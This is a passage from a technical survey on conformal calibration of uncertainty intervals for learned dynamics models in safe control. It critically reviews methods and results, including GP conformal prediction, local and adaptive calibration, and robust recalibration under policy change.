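[(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where the matrix and y now include the new point. This is a linear function of ỹ, so the ranking of the scores can change only at the finitely many values where two scores are equal. The algorithm checks those values and the gaps between them. Papadopoulos also has a version that divides the errors by a term based on the GP's predictive variance, which makes the interval narrower where the GP is more certain.

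The guarantee is the same as for split conformal prediction. Strictly, it also requires that the hyperparameters either do not depend on these data or are refit for every ỹ, though refitting would remove the shortcut.

### Separate hyperparameters for the width

A single multiplier can correct the average width of the intervals but not how the width varies with x. Suppose held-out errors in the one-observation example are typically 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.35 at x = 1. A GP with ℓ = 1 has standard deviations for new measurements of 0.14 and 0.80 at these points, so a multiplier that fits at x = 0 makes the interval at x = 1 more than twice as wide as necessary. With ℓ = 3, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.35, so the same multiplier fits at both points.

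In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023), Capone and colleagues therefore use two GPs with the same training data. One has maximum-likelihood hyperparameters and supplies the mean. The other supplies only the width, with hyperparameters chosen on held-out data. To find the curve that should lie above a share p of the measurements, the method does the following:

1. For any candidate hyperparameters θ, divide each held-out error, with its sign, by the standard deviation σ(θ, x).
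2. Set β to the value that exceeds a share p of these scores. It can be negative.
3. Choose the θ that makes the sum of β²σ²(θ, x) over the held-out inputs as small as possible.

A 95 per cent interval lies between the curves for p = 0.025 and p = 0.975. Each curve has its own β and θ, so the interval can extend further above the mean than below it. For other values of p, the method interpolates between fitted curves, with constraints that stop them from crossing.

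According to the theorem, a new measurement lies below the curve for p with a probability within 1/(n + 1) of p. The proof has a gap because it establishes this result for curves that do not depend on the held-out data, then applies it to curves fitted to those data on the grounds that it holds for every curve in the class. But the method picks the curve that looks narrowest on the held-out points, and some curves look narrow there by chance. Choosing θ on one held-out set and β on another would fix the proof but require more data.

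### Narrower intervals on seven data sets

Capone and colleagues tested the method on seven public regression data sets, none of them from a controller in operation. They usually trained on 60 per cent of the data and split the rest equally between calibration and testing, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average width of the 95 per cent interval. "Rescaled GP" is a 2018 method by Kuleshov and colleagues that multiplies the ordinary standard deviation by a calibrated factor. The neural network is a later method by Kuleshov and Deshpande.

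| Data set | Separate hyperparameters | Rescaled GP | Neural network | Uncalibrated GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.76 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 7.4 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.76 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 11 |
| Car fuel use | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 11 |
| Wine quality | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Concrete strength | 0.93 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Facebook comments | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

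The new intervals were between about a third and just over half as wide as those of the rescaled GP. Both methods had almost the same calibration error, which is the squared difference between intended and observed shares, averaged over 21 values of p. The printed formula shows a sum, but only an average fits the figures. On the Boston data the error was 0.003, a typical difference of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the uncalibrated GP. With about 100 held-out and 100 test cases, chance would produce most of the 5.5 points, so the gap in the proof seems to have done little harm to the average calibration.

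For safety, the tails matter more than the average. The calibration error does not measure how many test outputs fell outside the 95 per cent intervals in the table, because the 21 values of p do not include 0.025 or 0.975. The negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises outputs to which a model assigns very low probability, is a warning sign on the Facebook data. It was 3.6 for the new method and −1.3 for the rescaled GP, so the new method's typical probability density was more than 100 times lower.

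The uncalibrated GPs also look poorly fitted. The interval widths suggest that the outputs were scaled to unit variance. If so, and if the outputs were roughly Gaussian, always predicting the mean would give an interval about 3.9 wide. Six of the seven uncalibrated intervals were wider than that. A better initial fit might have left less for the second set of hyperparameters to correct.

The paper's supplement compares "100 per cent" intervals with those from the 2022 box of hyperparameters:

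| Data set | Outputs outside, new | Outputs outside, box | Width, new | Width, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.376% | 0.017% | 1.2 | 28.3 |
| Car fuel use | 0.40% | 0.65% | 1.7 | 24.1 |
| Wine quality | 0.072% | 0.096% | 4.7 | 24.8 |

The difference in width is striking, but the violation rates are hard to interpret. Capone and colleagues report ten repetitions. Even if each one tested the whole Boston data set, there would be only 5,060 cases in total, so a single miss would give a rate of at least 0.020 per cent. They also call these misses violations of a uniform error bound, although they checked noisy outputs at test inputs and not the function everywhere.

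Because the method searches for the narrowest curve, it can choose a longer length-scale than maximum likelihood would. Capone and colleagues show that, far from the training data, its intervals widen less than those of most other methods. The narrower intervals are an improvement where held-out points confirm them, but in a region with neither training nor held-out points, there are no data to check them against.

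### Coverage on average

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. If 10 per cent of a car's data comes from wet corners, an interval can contain every measurement on dry road and none in the wet, and still have 90 per cent coverage. The theorem by Ma and colleagues wrongly assumes that the coverage holds for every fixed starting state. Subtracting α from the share of verified starting states, instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α, corrects this. With 95 per cent of the states verified and α = 0.1, the correction lowers the bound only from 85.5 to 85 per cent, before the allowance for sampling error.

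The guarantee also applies to the next noisy measurement, not to f. A weaker guarantee for f follows if the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. If f(x) lies above the interval, the measurement then has at least a 50 per cent chance of lying above it too, and the same is true when f(x) lies below. So f is outside the interval at most twice as often as the measurement, and a 90 per cent interval contains f(x) for at least 80 per cent of inputs on average.

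Neither guarantee is a uniform error bound. A narrow dip in f that covers 0.01 per cent of the inputs hardly affects the average, even if the optimiser selects exactly those inputs. A robust controller that uses a conformal interval as its uncertainty set therefore loses the guarantees that Fiedler and colleagues and Koller and colleagues prove.

### Separate thresholds for normal and slippery ground

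Ideally, the intervals would have 90 per cent coverage at each individual input, but without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this from finite data unless its intervals are uselessly wide. Local conformal prediction instead divides the inputs into groups and calibrates each group separately, so the proof for split conformal prediction applies within each group.

In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) tested conformal calibration on a simulated robot that drives over normal and slippery ground. Their dynamics model is linear with Gaussian noise, not a GP. It is correct on normal ground, but on slippery ground the robot's velocity and acceleration have 1.3 times the predicted effect. They calibrated the size of the ellipsoid that the model predicts for the next state. The same procedure would work with a GP's mean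 and standard deviation.

Their method compresses the camera's view of the ground into six numbers. A decision tree then groups transitions by velocity, control input and these six numbers, so that each group has errors of similar size. Building the tree and setting the thresholds on separate parts of the data keeps the thresholds valid. The ranges below are across four maps, with 30 drives per map and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The size is relative to the smallest ellipsoid of the same shape that would reach the target.

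| Calibration | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Size, normal ground | Drives that reached every goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0–33% |
| One threshold | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0% |
| Local, data from the same map | 91% | 93–94% | 1.1 | 100% |
| Local, data from other maps | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 100% |

A single threshold made the intervals far too wide on normal ground and too narrow on slippery ground. In the driving test, it performed even worse than no calibration. The ellipsoids were so large that every candidate plan appeared to lead to a collision, and the planner drove toward the goal anyway because it treated collisions as a cost rather than a hard limit. An interval that is too wide can therefore cause a crash if the controller has no safe action to fall back on.

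Local calibration needs enough data in every group. Marques and Berenson had between 176,000 and 242,000 transitions for the version that used other maps, and each group had at least 300 in the data used to build the tree. That is plenty for a failure rate of 10 per cent, but a rate of 0.1 per cent would need 999 transitions in each group's calibration set. Some settings of the tree and the image encoder also produced poor groups with too little coverage.

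The coverage figures come from transitions on a regular grid of positions, velocities and inputs, not from states that the planner chose. The guarantee applies to one step. For later steps, the planner estimates what the camera would see from predicted positions, and Marques and Berenson claim no guarantee for the whole plan.

### When the controller changes the data

A well-calibrated interval can lose coverage once a controller uses it. Suppose an interval has 90 per cent coverage and all its misses occur in fast corners, which make up 10 per cent of the held-out data. If an engineer installs a faster controller that spends 30 per cent of its time in such corners, the miss rate rises to 30 per cent. This happens even though the car, the GP and the interval are unchanged, because the new states are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

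Many controllers are designed on the assumption that errors under the running controller are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) makes this assumption in its guarantee for a controller that plans from camera images with a learned model that is not a GP. The assumption is reasonable if the calibration data come from the final controller, but recalibrating usually changes the controller again.

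### Updating the interval while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction drops exchangeability and corrects the interval after each step. It replaces the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes over time:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest measurement fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a learning rate. A miss lowers αₜ, so the next interval tends to be wider, and a hit raises it slightly. When αₜ is zero or less, the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, so αₜ never falls below −η. Adding up the updates over K steps then gives

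share of misses ≤ α + (α₀ + η)/(ηK)

If α, α₀ and η all equal 0.05, at most 5.2 per cent of 1,000 measurements can fall outside their intervals. This holds for any sequence of data, including data from a car with new tyres.

The guarantee is weak in a different way because it covers only the long-run average. A rule that gives an infinitely wide interval at 19 of every 20 steps and an empty one at the other would also satisfy it. The interval also widens only after a miss, which may be too late. With the settings above, two misses in a row can make the interval infinitely wide, and the controller then needs a backup.

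Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, applied the rule to an exact GP and to two faster approximations built from sinusoids. For safety, they calibrated the error in a safety condition instead of using the posterior variance. The condition requires that a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, shrink by no more than a set fraction per step. The controller accepts an input only if the condition is predicted to hold with a margin of at least the calibrated error.

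Neither a simulated mobile robot nor a simulated pendulum left its safe set under any of the three models, in 10 learning processes of 50 episodes each with a target failure rate of 5 per cent. In the ablation tests, which used one of the wave-based models, the robot hit the obstacle when the calibrated margin was removed. Zhou and colleagues do not report the coverage of their intervals. Their theorem states a 95 per cent probability at each step, but adaptive calibration guarantees that rate only as a long-run average.

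Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, calibrated the same kind of condition with separate upper and lower limits. The dynamics were known and only the noise was unknown, so no GP was involved. They ran 100 simulations for each of three kinds of noise, again with a 5 per cent target:

| Controller | Mobile robot, safe runs | Quadrotor, safe runs | Smallest h, mobile robot | Smallest h, quadrotor |
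|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0% | 40–45% | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| Symmetric interval | 100% | 100% | 0.027–0.032 | 0.086–0.104 |
| Separate limits | 100% | 100% | 0.006–0.012 | 0.042–0.057 |

The separate limits let both robots pass closer to the obstacle without touching it. This paper also does not report coverage, and the absence of collisions is not a substitute, because a miss, where the safety condition is off by more than the margin at one step, can occur without causing a collision.

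In flight, a controller may also lack the true values it needs to check its predictions. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, address this for a simulated quadcopter with an adaptive neural network, not a GP. The quadcopter has no measurements of the rates of change that the network predicts, so they calibrate the accumulated effect of the disturbance and the learning error over time. Their coverage and safety guarantees again apply over the long run.

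### Adding a margin for the next policy

A robust variant is meant to protect the next controller before it runs. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues studied a simulated car passing a pedestrian who reacts to it. Their predictor is a fixed path for the pedestrian, not a GP. They calibrated the radius of a tube around that path, using the largest error over each walk as the score.

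While the tube's radius is large, the car keeps its distance and the pedestrian walks almost as predicted. The measured errors are small, so ordinary recalibration shrinks the tube. The car then passes closer, and the pedestrian swerves out of the tube. Ordinary recalibration had nearly zero coverage in the early episodes, against a target of 90 per cent.

The robust version assumes that a change in the radius can change the pedestrian's path by at most κ times as much. If q is the newly calibrated radius and r_old the previous one, the new radius r has to satisfy

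r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|

For κ < 1 and q below r_old, the smallest solution is r = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ). In a second simulation with quadcopters, κ was 0.6, r_old was 8 metres and q was about 1.3 metres. The first update therefore reduced the radius to 3.8 metres, whereas ordinary recalibration would have reduced it to about 1.3 metres.

In both simulations, the robust version kept the tube's coverage and the share of safe runs at or above 90 per cent. The quadcopters had no collisions under any of the methods, including ordinary recalibration, so the only benefit shown is better coverage in the pedestrian test. The theorem guarantees 90 per cent safety in each episode, with 95 per cent confidence over the calibration data, provided the first radius is safe and κ is correct. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the radius converges, but only for κ below one third, which excludes the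 quadcopter simulation.

The difficult part is κ, which depends on Lipschitz constants for the pedestrian's behaviour and for the planner. For a GP controller, the engineer would need a similar limit on how much the GP's errors can grow as the machine moves into new states. That limit depends on how fast the unknown function can change, which the engineer can't determine from held-out data from the old controller.
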